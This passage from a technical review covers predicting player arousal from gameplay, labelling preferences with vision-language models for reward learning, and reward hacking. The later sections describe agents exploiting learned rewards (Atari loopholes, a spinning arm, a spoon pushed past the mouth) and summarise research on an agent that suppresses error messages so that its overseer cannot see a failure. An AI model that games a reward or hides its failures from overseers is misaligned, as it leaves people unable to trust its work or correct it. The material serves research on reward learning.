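Annotators who compare two clips of an agent judge how well it played. Other research uses gameplay video to predict how tense or engaged a person felt from moment to moment. These annotators report their own feelings, so nobody else can correct their answers. Researchers usually rank the clips using a curve that the annotator draws while watching the video, rather than asking the annotator to choose between clips.

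Most of these studies ask about arousal. Melhart, Liapis and Yannakakis (2021), in *The Arousal video Game AnnotatIoN (AGAIN) Dataset*, explained it to participants as tension, excitement, exhilaration or readiness, the opposite of boredom or calm. Arousal is the intensity of a feeling, not how pleasant it is, so even a perfect prediction of it would not show which moments a player enjoyed.

The AGAIN dataset contains 1,116 recordings, or 37 hours, from 124 people who each played nine short games: three racing games, three shooters and three platform games. Because playing takes too much attention for people to report their arousal at the same time, they played for two minutes, then watched their recording and moved a cursor up or down as they remembered feeling more or less aroused. The tool, RankTrace, sets no upper limit, so someone who has marked one fight as very tense can still mark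 the next one higher. Melhart and colleagues accept that reporting afterwards can introduce its own biases.

### From a trace to ordered pairs

Pinitas, Makantasis and colleagues (2022), in *RankNEAT*, converted the traces from AGAIN's three platform games into pairs. They rescaled each trace to run from 0 to 1, shifted it by one second to allow for reaction time, and averaged it over windows of three seconds. A two-minute recording gives 40 windows. If $\lambda_i$ is the average for window $i$, that window ranks above window $j$ when

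$$\lambda_i - \lambda_j > P_t,$$

where $P_t$ is a threshold that the experimenter chooses. Pairs with a smaller gap in either direction drop out. Suppose three windows average 0.20, 0.30 and 0.60. With a threshold of 0.15, the third window ranks above the other two, and the pair formed by the first two drops out. With a threshold of 0.35, only the pair of 0.20 and 0.60 remains.

Forty windows form 780 pairs. The contractors in the Atari experiments took three to five seconds per comparison, so they would have judged only 24 to 40 pairs in two minutes. But all 780 pairs come from one trace, and a ranking of 40 windows contains at most 159 bits of information.

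Rescaling also discards how strongly each player reacted overall, because every trace then runs from 0 to 1, whether the player barely reacted or was gripped throughout. Both windows in a pair therefore come from the same recording, much as both moments in a Playhouse comparison came from the same episode, and the learned score can't be used to tell which of two games is more exciting.

Melhart and colleagues used only pairs of neighbouring windows and dropped those that differed by less than 10% of the session's range. This removed 77% of the pairs, so players reported little change most of the time. There is no standard threshold, and *Privileged Contrastive Pretraining for Multimodal Affect Modelling* (2025) uses 0.2 for the same three platform games.

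### Scoring each window

The *RankNEAT* experiments used a frozen vision transformer, pretrained to classify ImageNet photographs, to turn the 72 frames of a window into a list of 768 numbers, $x$. The ranking layer computes a weighted sum of these numbers, $f(x)=w\cdot x$, and the difference between two windows' scores goes into the usual logistic curve. Training adjusts only the 768 weights in $w$.

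The transformer was built for single images, so the researchers copied its first-layer weights 72 times, once for each frame. Because the copies are identical, this amounts to adding the frames together, and the order of the frames within a window can't affect the window's score. But the order shows whether an enemy is approaching or retreating, which may matter a great deal to the player.

The researchers compared two ways of finding the weights, ordinary gradient descent and RankNEAT. RankNEAT keeps a population of 100 rankers, randomly changes their weights and deletes some of their connections, and breeds from those that fit the training pairs best. The two methods' best accuracies were always within three percentage points of each other. The table shows RankNEAT's best accuracies.

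| Game | Players | Threshold 0.15 | Threshold 0.25 | Threshold 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endless | 103 | 68.1% | 70.6% | 76.2% |
| Pirates! | 92 | 63.6% | 65.2% | 67.8% |
| Run'N'Gun | 67 | 68.4% | 70.6% | 73.6% |

These accuracies are somewhat too favourable because they are the highest that the rankers reached on the test pairs at any point in training. Raising the threshold from 0.15 to 0.50 increases accuracy but leaves only 28% of the pairs. The threshold also applies to the test pairs, so the improvement may come from an easier test rather than a better ranker.

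### Score, time and other simple cues

The first attempt to predict a player's arousal from the screen alone showed how simple cues could help. In *From Pixels to Affect*, Makantasis, Liapis and Yannakakis (2019) recorded 25 people playing Survival Shooter, in which the player has 60 seconds to shoot hostile toys, and had 45 recordings after cleaning. They labelled each moment as high or low by whether it was above or below the average of its own trace, rather than forming pairs. Their small convolutional networks started from random weights and took greyscale images as input.

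The best network classified 74% of moments correctly from a quarter of a second of video, compared with 51% for always choosing the more common class. Accuracy from a single frame was 70%. When the researchers left out moments close to the average, which made up 44% of the total, the best accuracy rose to 78%. They also report 98% accuracy, but this is the best result for one held-out recording. *The Pixels and Sounds of Emotion* (2021) later extended the approach to the game's sound.

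A map of the areas that most influenced one network's output highlighted the score at the top of the screen. The score rises as the game goes on, and reported arousal also tended to rise, with 807 increases and 297 decreases in the traces. Makantasis and colleagues acknowledge that the score and the time remaining would be simple indicators of arousal. They did not report how well either would predict arousal alone, or repeat the test with both covered. Christiano and colleagues had blacked out the score in their Atari experiments for this reason.

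Arousal drifts upwards in AGAIN too. Of the changes between neighbouring windows that exceed the 10% threshold, 57% are increases, so always picking the later window would be right 57% of the time (54% to 59% in individual games). The drift can add up over longer gaps. As an illustration, if five independent changes of equal size lie between two windows, and each has a 57% chance of being an increase, the later window is higher about 63% of the time. *RankNEAT* compares its accuracies with a baseline of 50%, which is probably too low for pairs drawn from anywhere in a recording. Its maps show the on-screen timer and score among the important areas.

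Melhart and colleagues made predictions from telemetry, the game's internal record of things like key presses and visible enemies, instead of video. Their random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, predicted the direction of clear changes with 58% to 82.5% accuracy, depending on the game. The lowest accuracy was for Shootout, where always picking the later window would also be right 58% of the time.

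They included every pair in both orders, which fixes the accuracy of blind guessing at 50%, and argue that this mitigates the effect of the drift. It does so only partly, because elapsed time is one of the 14 general features they gave the models, and a model can learn from it that later windows tend to rank higher. The stronger evidence is that models given none of the general features did at least as well in most games as models given only those features, and significantly better in four. Elapsed time is therefore unlikely to explain the highest accuracies. Telemetry is still in use. *Resource-Constrained Affect Modelling via Variance Regularisation Pruning* (Pinitas et al., 2026) uses gameplay features from Endless, Solid and Shootout.

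Xia, Khan and colleagues (2026) report the most complete recent results for video in *Emoception*, which covers all nine games. They used ViViT, a video transformer pretrained on clips of human actions, as the encoder. Training only one of its layers and a new output layer, 8% of the 89 million weights, worked about as well as training all of them. The network takes six seconds of play and predicts whether arousal was higher, lower or unchanged in the second half compared with the first. There is no threshold, so even tiny changes count. The table compares the network's accuracy with that of a random forest trained on game features and a baseline that always answers "higher".

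| Game | Always "higher" | Random forest | Video transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyCars | 47.1% | 54.7% | 56.5% |
| Solid | 50.9% | 55.6% | 61.4% |
| ApexSpeed | 49.3% | 56.7% | 59.1% |
| Heist! | 50.9% | 60.8% | 63.6% |
| TopDown | 50.8% | 58.8% | 60.4% |
| Shootout | 56.8% | 57.0% | 58.6% |
| Endless | 50.0% | 59.4% | 56.3% |
| Pirates! | 49.3% | 52.9% | 57.0% |
| Run'N'Gun | 48.9% | 51.3% | 57.8% |

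The video transformer beats the constant answer by 2 to 13 points. The gain is again smallest in Shootout, where enemies appear faster and faster and there is little else to predict from. In Endless, the random forest is more accurate than the video transformer, partly because it favours the most common answer.

### Unseen players

A studio would want predictions for people who have not annotated anything. *RankNEAT* and the AGAIN random forests were tested on such people, since no player appears in both training and test data. *From Pixels to Affect* holds out one recording at a time, but each participant made two, so the training data usually included the same person's other game.

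Xia and colleagues cut each session into six-second blocks and assigned the blocks to training or test, so the network trains on other parts of the sessions it is tested on. They argue that holding out whole players would test the network on unfamiliar styles of play and could confuse style with emotion. They also note that the encoder's features for different players overlap, with no visible pattern identifying each person, and that individual players report a wide range of changes, so recognising a player would not reveal what they reported.

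The last two points reasonably answer the worry that the network recognises people, but a model used on new players has to handle unfamiliar styles of play. A more basic problem is that the training and test samples can overlap. Xia and colleagues intended the blocks to prevent this, but their sample counts come to about 117 per two-minute session, so a six-second sample must start at almost every second. A sample that starts at the end of one block shares five of its six seconds with the first sample of the next block, which may be on the other side of the split. Their accuracies are therefore likely to be too high for new players, by an unknown amount.

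Even a split by player doesn't test whether a model captures personal differences, because all these models give the same score to the same footage, whoever was playing. Cleaning the data also hides some disagreement. Melhart and colleagues removed 69 sessions because their traces were too unlike the rest. They checked these sessions and found that most of the players had had technical problems or had marked good and bad events instead of arousal. The same step would also have removed a player who simply reacted in an unusual way.

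### Unseen games

*GameVibe* (Barthet, Kaselimi and colleagues, 2024) provides data for testing whether predictions carry over between games. The corpus has four one-minute clips from each of 30 first-person shooters, from Doom to Apex Legends. Twenty viewers each watched 30 clips, one per game, and turned a mouse wheel as their own engagement rose or fell. Five viewers annotated each clip. The instructions defined high engagement as tension, excitement and readiness, and low engagement as boredom and low interest.

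The viewers first did two exercises with known answers, tracing the brightness of a green screen and the pitch of a sound. On average they were right in 71.5% of time windows. Their reports of engagement are presumably no more precise, which limits how accurately any model can predict them. Viewers also differed in what engaged them. A strict filter, which discards the 20% of traces least similar to any other, discarded all five traces for one clip of Superhot.

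*Across-Game Engagement Modelling via Few-Shot Learning* (Pinitas, Makantasis and Yannakakis, 2024) trained classifiers on some of these shooters and tested them on others. The classifiers had to tell high engagement from low in one-second windows, using features from four frozen video encoders. With ordinary training, average accuracy was between 50% and 51% for every encoder, so what the classifiers learned about engagement in one set of games did not transfer to another.

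The researchers then gave the model a few labelled windows from each new game, and accuracy rose to as much as 93%. However, a model can do well on this test largely by recognising the game. The test treats high engagement in Doom and high engagement in Fortnite as separate classes, and in each trial the model must assign new windows to one of five classes drawn at random. Often only one of the five belongs to the right game, so recognising the game is enough. With seven test games there are 14 classes, and the chance that the other class from the same game is also among the five is 4 in 13. A program that recognised the game perfectly, and guessed at random when both of its classes were present, would be right 85% of the time. That program would also average 85% across the four parts of the dataset, while the best real average with one labelled window per class was 84%.

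Trials with ten classes are more convincing. The same program would average 66%, while the best models reached 77% with one labelled window per class and 86% with five, so they had learned more than which game was being played. But each part of the dataset contains only one clip per game, so the labelled windows come from the same minute of play as the test windows and may be right next to them. Recognising a corridor or a firefight from a second earlier would help a lot. Pinitas and colleagues conclude that their models can distinguish levels of engagement in unseen games, but they didn't test them on a second clip from the same new game.

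Melhart, Barthet and Yannakakis (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Capture Video Game Engagement?*, did hold out whole clips, though from games that were also in the training data. The paper is mainly about general models not trained on these labels, but it also trains two ordinary networks for comparison. One used features from DINOv2, a frozen image encoder, and the other learned from raw pixels. Both predicted whether engagement rose or fell between two frames. They averaged 0.45 and 0.49 respectively on macro F1, which gives both answers equal weight and on which a coin toss would score about 0.5.

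The researchers point out that the corpus is small and that the test used both new footage and a new group of annotators. Either change could explain the failure. Barthet and colleagues cite earlier work with better results on unseen clips of a familiar game. *Emotions as Ambiguity-aware Ordinal Representations* (2025) uses the harder test of holding out three whole games at a time.

Telemetry may carry over to new games more easily than pixels. *RankNEAT* cites earlier work in which well-designed gameplay measures predicted arousal in unseen games of the same genre. A count of visible enemies means much the same thing in any shooter, whereas an image encoder has to recognize them in each game's graphics style.

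## Labels from vision-language models instead of people

An annotator works from a description of the goal and a view of what happened. A vision-language model accepts both as input, so it can label comparisons without being trained on the game. The rest of the method stays the same. A small reward model learns from the labels and scores every frame, because running the vision-language model at every step of the agent's training would take far too long.

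### How the substitution works

*RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) introduced the version that most later studies build on or compare against. In one task, a simulated robot arm must push a football into a goal. While the arm practises, software stores pictures of the scene, draws two at random and sends them to the vision-language model with the written goal "to move the soccer ball into the goal". The software first prompts the model to describe what each image shows and whether they differ in terms of the goal. It then sends that answer back in a second prompt and requests a single number: 0 if the first image is better, 1 if the second is, and −1 if there is no difference or the answer was unsure.

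The program discards every pair labelled −1. These include ties, which the Atari studies kept. It uses the other labels to train a convolutional network with the usual Bradley-Terry loss, except that each "clip" is a single image. The robot arm then practises using the network's scores as rewards, which adds new images to the pool. On the robot-arm tasks, the program requested 40 comparisons every 4,000 steps, up to 20,000.

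The tests covered CartPole, in which an agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and six tasks in robotics simulators. None was a video game. The labels came from GPT-4V for folding a cloth and from Gemini Pro for the other tasks. On six of the seven tasks, agents trained with these labels did at least as well as agents trained with labels from the simulator's true reward. They did better at sweeping a cube into a hole, perhaps because the hand-written reward also rewarded grasping the cube, which the task doesn't require. To make the images easier to judge, the researchers made the robot arm transparent in the three tasks that had one, so that it never hid the object. The policy received exact positions, so it didn't have to interpret images.

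Wang and colleagues also asked the model to score single images from 0 to 1, which did worse than comparisons on every task. For opening a drawer, the reward fitted to these scores stayed at zero throughout, probably because the model gave nearly every image a zero. This is decent evidence that comparisons work better than scores, at least with the models of 2024. *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) argues instead that ratings of single observations make better use of each query.

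### Pairs that the model cannot tell apart

In all seven tasks, the model gave more right labels than wrong ones, and its accuracy generally rose with the difference in progress between the two images. *SPEAR* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured this pattern using pairs of frames from successful demonstrations of four simulated robot-arm tasks. It averaged the answers of five open models, using a prompt that encouraged caution.

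| Frames between the two images | No preference given | Correct when a preference was given |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 75.9% | 61.5% |
| 6–10 | 70.5% | 84.9% |
| 11–20 | 67.4% | 97.1% |
| 21–30 | 48.3% | 99.2% |
| 31 or more | 28.3% | 99.7% |

Overall, the models were right 92.3% of the time when they gave a preference, but they gave none for many pairs. Pairs from a demonstration are also easy to judge, because the later frame is almost always better. Frames from an agent in the middle of training are messier and may be harder to compare.

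Queries that return no preference waste computing time. Wu and colleagues used a model with 78 billion weights, which took about 30 seconds per query on a machine with eight data-centre graphics processors. When they used RL-VLM-F to train a robot arm to open a drawer, the arm needed 1,640 queries to reach a success rate of 30%. The model gave no preference on 56% of them, so 13.6 hours of computing produced 729 usable labels. At the 750 labels an hour assumed in the Atari work, one person could have supplied that many in about an hour.

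The paper's method, SPEAR, trains a small network to predict whether the vision-language model will give a preference on a pair. It multiplies that probability by an estimate of how much the reward model would learn from the label, then sends the vision-language model the pairs with high products, avoiding near-duplicates. The share of wasted queries fell to 30%, and SPEAR reached the same success rate after 960 queries and 9.1 hours.

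An experiment tested the two parts of this rule separately, using simulated labels programmed to fail as often as the real models. The final success rate was 14% with random pairs, 21% with the pairs about which the reward model was most uncertain, 70% with pairs likely to get an answer, and 81% with both criteria combined. This may also help explain why choosing pairs by disagreement did so little for the Atari agents of Christiano and colleagues. The pairs on which the reward networks disagree may often be pairs that an annotator can't judge either.

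### Ranking several images in one query

Katkuri and colleagues, whose use of the Plackett-Luce model came up earlier, tried to get more from each query by having GPT-5.6 Luna rank three, four or five images at once. On three simulated robot-arm tasks, a run took 728 calls to the model, compared with 1,456 for RL-VLM-F. The reduction has little to do with ranking, since labeling ordinary pairs with a single prompt also took 728 calls. RL-VLM-F takes twice as many because it makes two calls per pair, one for the analysis and one for the label.

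Training on rankings did not clearly produce better robots than training on pairs, although each ranking contains more information. RL-VLM-F, which uses pairs, opened the drawer in 92% of attempts, compared with 86% for the best ranking length. Rankings did better at closing a door (54% against 39%) and pressing a button (41% against 28%), but each figure averages five runs with very different outcomes, and the best length varied by task. Katkuri and colleagues don't report label accuracy, so we can't tell whether longer rankings made the model's judgements worse.

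A smaller test in the same study supports the lesson from SPEAR. With only 182 rankings of three images each, the drawer opened in 27% of attempts when software picked the images at random and in 93% when it picked them from different stages of the task. Each average covers only three runs, but the gap is large.

The choice of model also matters, and its effect is hard to predict. Katkuri and colleagues trained no successful robot with Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model. Wu and colleagues used the same model to train a physical robot arm on three tasks, with 500 to 720 comparisons per task, but they also guided the robot's early practice with a rough reward that a model had written as code.

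### Minecraft

*VLM-AR3L* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to a real game, using four short Minecraft tasks: fighting a spider, milking a cow, shearing a sheep and hunting a cow. The agent starts with the right tool in hand and the animal nearby, and it sees only the screen. The study also covers CartPole and five tasks in robotics simulators.

The labels again compare single images. Chen and colleagues explain that vision-language models are still less reliable at reasoning about video or many images in complex scenes, but they give no figure for this. Comparing only single images is a serious restriction for gameplay, where a goal may depend on movement.

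To check the labels, the researchers put together 100 image pairs per task. In half of them, the second image was closer to the goal. In the other half, where it was not, "unsure" counted as a correct answer. The table shows how often Gemini 2.0 Flash was right, followed by the success rates of agents trained in different ways.

| Task | Gemini labels correct | RL-VLM-F | VLM-AR3L | Hand-written reward |
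|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fight a spider | 82% | 53% | 85% | 99% |
| Milk a cow | 78% | 50% | 95% | 38% |
| Shear a sheep | 80% | 47% | 70% | 67% |
| Hunt a cow | 76% | 29% | 52% | 58% |

Labels that were wrong a fifth of the time matched or beat a hand-written reward on two tasks and came close on a third. The success rates are somewhat inflated because they come from the best saved version of the agent in each of three runs. With 100 pairs per task, the label accuracies have a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

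If the errors are random, a label that is right 80% of the time carries at most 0.28 bits, compared with 0.53 to 0.71 bits for a person who errs on 5% to 10% of pairs. Conveying the same information would therefore take roughly two to two and a half times as many model labels. A model can label quickly enough to make up the difference. VLM-AR3L labels 50 pairs for every 1,000 steps of play, or 50,000 for a million steps. Phi-3.5-Vision, a small open model that takes 0.38 seconds per query on a consumer graphics card, would need just over five hours to label 50,000 pairs, while a person who spent four seconds on each would need 56. Chen and colleagues give no such figure for Gemini because they timed only models they could run on their own hardware.

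Small changes to the prompt had large effects on accuracy. Phi-3.5-Vision was right on 58% of the milking pairs when the prompt asked which image was better and allowed "no difference", and on 90% when it asked only whether the second image was more likely to achieve the goal. Gemini's accuracy on the spider task fell from 82% to 62% when the prompt made it describe both images first, although Wang and colleagues had found that a separate analysis usually helped. A developer would need some trusted labels, presumably from people, to learn which prompt works.

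CLIP, an older kind of model that measures how well an image matches a text, did much worse as a source of rewards. The agent trained on its rewards almost never caught the fleeing cow. *Subgoals as Compass* (2026) gets better rewards from CLIP by giving it a few labelled pictures of the stages of a task, in order, so that the reward depends on which stage the agent has reached. The method needed no comparisons and was tested in MiniGrid, a set of simple grid worlds.

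### Scoring the change between two frames

RL-VLM-F and VLM-AR3L used the same general model for labels, so the difference in Minecraft came from the reward. RL-VLM-F gives each image a score. VLM-AR3L does this too, but it also trains a second network on the same labels. This network takes two images and estimates the probability $p$ that the first is closer to the goal. During play, it compares the current frame with the one 16 steps earlier, in both orders:

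$$r_{\text{rel}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } p(\text{now},\text{earlier})>0.52 \text{ and } p(\text{earlier},\text{now})<0.48,\\ -1 & \text{if the reverse holds,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The agent's reward is the average of this number and the current frame's own score, after scaling both to the same range.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the advantage with a toy task in which an agent must keep moving clockwise around a ring. A score assigned to each position can't keep rising for a whole lap, because it must return to its starting value, and an agent trained on such a score failed. A network that compares two positions can reward every step of every lap. The drawback is that VLM-AR3L lacks the protection against loops that the Playhouse reward had. If its network wrongly ranks each frame in some cycle above the one before, an agent could collect reward there indefinitely.

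Training the second network also worked better than sending the two frames to the general model at every step, and needed about a twentieth of the queries. It probably worked better because a network fitted to many noisy labels averages out some of their errors.

### Shaping with poor labels

Errors matter less if the learned score only guides an agent towards a goal that something else checks. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, assume that the environment already gives a reward of 1 for each step on which the task is complete and 0 otherwise. An agent may practise for a long time before it sees the first 1. Their method trains a score $\Phi$ on model labels, as RL-VLM-F does, and adds its change to the reward:

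$$r'_t = r_t + \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t).$$

If the score of the final state is set to zero, the discounted sum of the added terms over an episode is $-\Phi(s_0)$. This total depends only on the starting state, so no policy can increase it. Bad labels can therefore slow learning but can't change which policy is best.

The labels were often wrong. The tests again used robotics simulators, with two open models small enough to run on one graphics processor. For each task, Müller and Kudenko took 100 images and had the model compare every combination in both orders, making 10,000 comparisons. Ovis2, with 16 billion weights, was right on 48% to 59% of comparisons in four tabletop tasks, where always choosing the first image would score 49.5%. Qwen3-VL, with 8 billion weights, was right on 60% to 75% in a simulated kitchen.

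Much of Ovis2's error came from a bias toward the second image, which it chose in 81% to 94% of comparisons. One remedy is to query each pair in both orders and keep only the consistent answers. In the published counts for the window task, Ovis2 chose the first image 639 times, so it can have answered consistently on at most 639 of the 4,950 pairs. Given its overall accuracy of 54.7%, at least 90% of those consistent answers must have been right. For opening a drawer, however, the same calculation shows that fewer than 40% were right. Ovis2 seems to have misinterpreted that scene, and keeping only consistent answers would have made its labels less accurate.

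Shaping sped up learning on all five tasks where the labels were better than chance, and helped slightly on the other two. Adding the learned score directly to the reward, without taking differences, interfered with learning on three of those five. In a further test, programmed labels brought clear gains when their accuracy was fixed at 60% or higher. Labels that were always wrong slowed the agent at first, but it eventually overtook an agent with no shaping. Some of the benefit may therefore come from pushing the agent to explore, whatever the labels favour.

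Müller and Kudenko also tried the mean absolute error, a loss that is supposed to cope better with wrong labels. It can't exceed 1, while the usual loss has no upper limit. When the reward model gives a label a 5% chance, the usual loss is 3.0 and the mean absolute error is 0.95. The change brought no improvement on four tasks, so they kept the usual loss. They suggest that the errors in the labels were not the kind it helps with. If a vision-language model picks the second image whenever it can't tell which is better, and the order is random, its labels on such pairs split evenly and act like ties.

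The method can't supply a reward where none exists. It would help an agent learn to open a window faster, but it wouldn't help one learn to keep level with traffic in Enduro unless some other program could recognise success.

### Judgements in SIMA 2

Google DeepMind's *SIMA 2* (2025) describes an agent built on Gemini that plays commercial 3D games from the screen, with a keyboard and mouse. In the games it trained on, it succeeded about twice as often as its predecessor. The agent first imitated human play, then practised on tasks where a program could verify success, for example by reading on-screen messages, so the gain did not come from learned judgements.

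When SIMA 2 enters an unfamiliar environment, one foundation model proposes tasks, the agent attempts them, and another model scores the attempts. The team reports that the agent learned new skills from scratch this way, with no further human play to imitate.

People still did some of the scoring. They watched recorded attempts and either judged whether the player had succeeded or compared two attempts at the same task. The team used these judgements to evaluate agents and to calibrate reward models. For evaluation tasks that no program could check, it collected five ratings per video because raters did not always agree, even about whether the player had succeeded.

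### Whose idea of good play

The advantage of model labels is that nobody has to watch the clips. A model can label pairs overnight and keep up with the agent's latest behaviour, which the human annotators in the Atari studies could not. Labels should also become more accurate as models improve. The Minecraft labels came from Gemini 2.0 Flash, which dates from December 2024.

Large models have less of a speed advantage than it seems, given the 13.6 hours in *SPEAR*. A more basic objection is that a general model may judge good play differently from a particular player or designer. Someone who asks for a village house "in the local style" has details in mind that the request leaves out, and the model will fill them in the same way every time. Disagreement among human labelers at least shows up in the labels, but thousands of consistent labels from one model can hide that they all reflect a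 single, possibly odd preference.

The accuracies above are only weak evidence about this, because they measure agreement with a simulator's reward or with progress towards a plain goal such as milking a cow. *RewardVerse* (2026) includes a more relevant comparison, though it uses AI-generated video rather than gameplay. Excluding ties, the best automatic judge not trained on the benchmark's source data agreed with people on 62% of pairs about which video better fitted its text prompt, and on 66% about which had better visual quality. A model trained on human labels from that source reached 72% and 76%. The benchmark comes from that model's training set, so the ten-point gap probably overstates the benefit of human labels.

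This question now matters more than whether a model can recognise competent play. General agents finished Minecraft in October 2026 from a stated goal, so skill at a game no longer requires a learned reward, but agents still need some source for taste and style. Smaller agents are still less skilled. In *What Makes a Good Move?* (2026), a 9-billion-parameter model trained on its own experience made 41.8% of the possible progress on GameWorld, a collection of games.

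A direct test would give the same pairs of gameplay videos to several people and a current model, then check whether the model agrees with each person as often as the other people do. The Minecraft videos in BEDD would suit this test well. A second experiment could measure how many of one person's labels a reward model must be trained on before it predicts that person's next choice better than the general model does. This would show when human labels are worth paying for. If a few dozen are enough, it would be worth having a person spend an hour labeling for any question of style.

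## When an agent optimises the learned score

A reward model that accurately predicts people's choices between recorded clips may still train a bad agent, because training takes the agent into situations that the clips did not show. Suppose the model is right about 999 situations in a thousand and badly overrates the other one. Its held-out accuracy barely drops, because few test clips show that situation. But an agent that can reach the situation and stay there will learn to do little else. Researchers call this reward hacking, where the agent raises the learned score through behaviour people would not want.

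The endless Pong rallies, which came from labels collected only at the start, are a simple case. Christiano and colleagues attribute them to the change in the situations the agent visits as it learns. The reward model had captured only part of the true reward, and maximising that part led to odd behaviour. An untrained Pong player loses many points and wins very few, so early clips probably contain clear evidence that losing a point is bad but little evidence that winning one is good.

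### Frozen reward models in Atari

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* reports a more demanding test, in which the experimenters froze the reward model from the best run of each game and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents whose reward model was still learning, even though it had a finished reward model from the start. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the predicted reward rose dramatically during training while the game's score collapsed. These reward models had generally tracked the true score on footage of the agents they had trained, but that footage could not reveal loopholes that only a new agent would find.

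*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* attributes the loopholes to coarse timing, because in some games an agent can exploit a reward that arrives at the wrong moment. Suppose a game gives one point for picking up a gem, and in nearly every labelled clip where the player gets within five steps of a gem, they go on to take it. A reward model could give 1 for the pick-up, or 0.2 for each of the five steps before it. A clip that shows the whole approach gets the same total either way, so the two versions predict almost the same labels. But an agent that paces back and forth beside the gem earns nothing under the first version and 5 points per 25-step clip under the second, as much as it would get for picking up five gems. The Playhouse reward, which rewards only changes in utility, would largely close this loophole.

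A frozen reward model that works for one agent may fail for a stronger one. Pan et al. studied agents trained on flawed hand-written rewards in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). More capable agents typically earned more of the flawed reward but less of the true one. Sometimes behaviour changed abruptly once capability passed a threshold, so tests on weaker agents would have given little warning.

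### Fresh labels as a repair

The usual reply is that the reward model should keep learning while the agent trains. If annotators keep comparing new clips, they will soon see the agent pacing beside the gem and mark it down. The Atari experiments support this, since lasting reward hacking appeared only when the reward model was frozen. With continuing labels, the true score sometimes fell while the predicted reward rose, especially when some labels were wrong, but these drops were temporary.

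Repairing the reward with new labels requires annotators for as long as the agent trains, and again whenever someone trains a new agent on the same reward. The repair also reaches the agent late. Under the largest Atari label schedule, the rate falls from about 50 labels per 100,000 steps at the start of training to about five at the end, so annotators provide few labels to correct a loophole that the agent finds near the end.

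The choice of clips also affects whether the annotator's labels can correct an exploit. The Atari software drew both clips from the latest round of play. If the agent exploits a loophole half the time, many pairs compare the exploit with ordinary play, and the labels can lower the exploit's score. If the agent exploits it all the time, most pairs show the exploit in both clips and end in a tie, which leaves the exploit's score relative to other behaviour unchanged. Pairing new clips with old ones would avoid these ties.

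Annotators must also recognise the fault, and sometimes they cause it, as with the "reward pits" that came from favouring apparent exploration.

### Cues that accompany success

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) examined causal confusion, in which a reward model can predict labels well by relying on something that merely accompanies success in the training data. The study used simulated robots and a program that labelled runs by the true reward. The reward model received measurements, such as joint angles and distances, instead of video. It trained on all 52,326 pairs that 324 runs can form and was tested on 1,770 pairs from 60 other runs.

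| Task | Test accuracy | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target with a two-jointed arm | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a person with a spoon | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch on a person's arm | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The two-jointed arm folded up and spun very fast instead of reaching for the target. In the labelled runs, faster movement went with slightly higher reward, so the reward model gave speed a small positive weight. This made little difference to any comparison at ordinary speeds, but the arm spun so much faster than in the labelled runs that the speed term outweighed everything else. The learned reward for spinning was 45.0, compared with 3.4 for an agent that had learned to reach the target, so the agent's training had worked as intended and the fault was in the learned reward.

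In the feeding task, the spoon nearly always approached the mouth from the front. Moving it further in that direction was good in almost every labelled run, so the learned reward kept rising as the spoon went past the mouth and behind the person's head. A correct reward would have started to fall at the mouth, but hardly any runs showed the spoon going past it.

The high test accuracies are less surprising given how Tien and colleagues made the runs. They replaced an expert agent's actions with random ones at six levels, from none to all. If each level supplied equally many runs, about five pairs in six compare different amounts of randomness. Most of these pairs are easy to rank, and many cues besides the true goal can distinguish the two runs.

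More data of the same kind did not reliably help. For the two-jointed arm, increasing the data from 780 pairs to 52,326 raised test accuracy from 93.9% to 96.6%, but the agent's true reward fell from −13.3 to −42.7, even though its success rate rose from 4% to 10%. In the feeding task, however, the same increase raised the success rate from 6% to 60%. With more labels, the reward model for a simulated running robot no longer clearly favoured bad running, probably because the true reward depended mainly on forward speed, which was one of the model's inputs.

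Tien and colleagues also tried two repairs. First, they penalised the agent for entering situations unlike those in the labelled runs, using a second network trained to recognise the difference. The agent found ways to exploit that network as well, and the results got worse. Second, they collected fresh labels after each round of training by comparing ten runs of the latest agent with each other and with the old runs, then updated the reward model. After 50 rounds, test error was still very low and the agent still performed badly. They describe this experiment as preliminary, but it contradicts the Atari result. It shows that continued labelling can fail even when the annotator makes no mistakes and compares new runs with old ones.

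Similar mistakes can arise when the reward itself is correct. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) cites CoinRun, a platform game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. Agents could learn to run right instead of going for the coin, a failure called goal misgeneralisation. In reward confusion, the reward model itself is wrong, so even an agent that perfectly maximises its score will do the wrong thing. A reward model trained on CoinRun clips would also be unable to distinguish going for the coin from running right until some clip showed a coin elsewhere.

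Missing information has a similar effect. When Tien and colleagues removed the measurements of the food from the reward model's input, success at feeding fell from 97% to 4%. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. An agent trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without those measurements, so only the reward model needed them. An Atari reward network has the same problem whenever the quality of play depends on something outside the quarter-second of video it takes as input.

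### Faults that the annotator cannot see

In other cases the person lacks the information. OpenAI's simulated hand, which only appeared to grasp an object, exploited the annotators' poor view of depth. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses such cases mathematically. In its main example, an agent installs software and a person judges it from a log. The agent can add an option to its command that suppresses error messages. If the log doesn't mention the software, either the agent never tried to install it or the installation failed and the agent hid the error.

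Lang and colleagues assume that the person forms a belief $B(s \mid o)$, the probability of each possible course of events $s$ given what is visible, $o$. The person then judges the average value under that belief:

$$G_{\text{obs}}(o) = \sum_s B(s \mid o)\,G(s),$$

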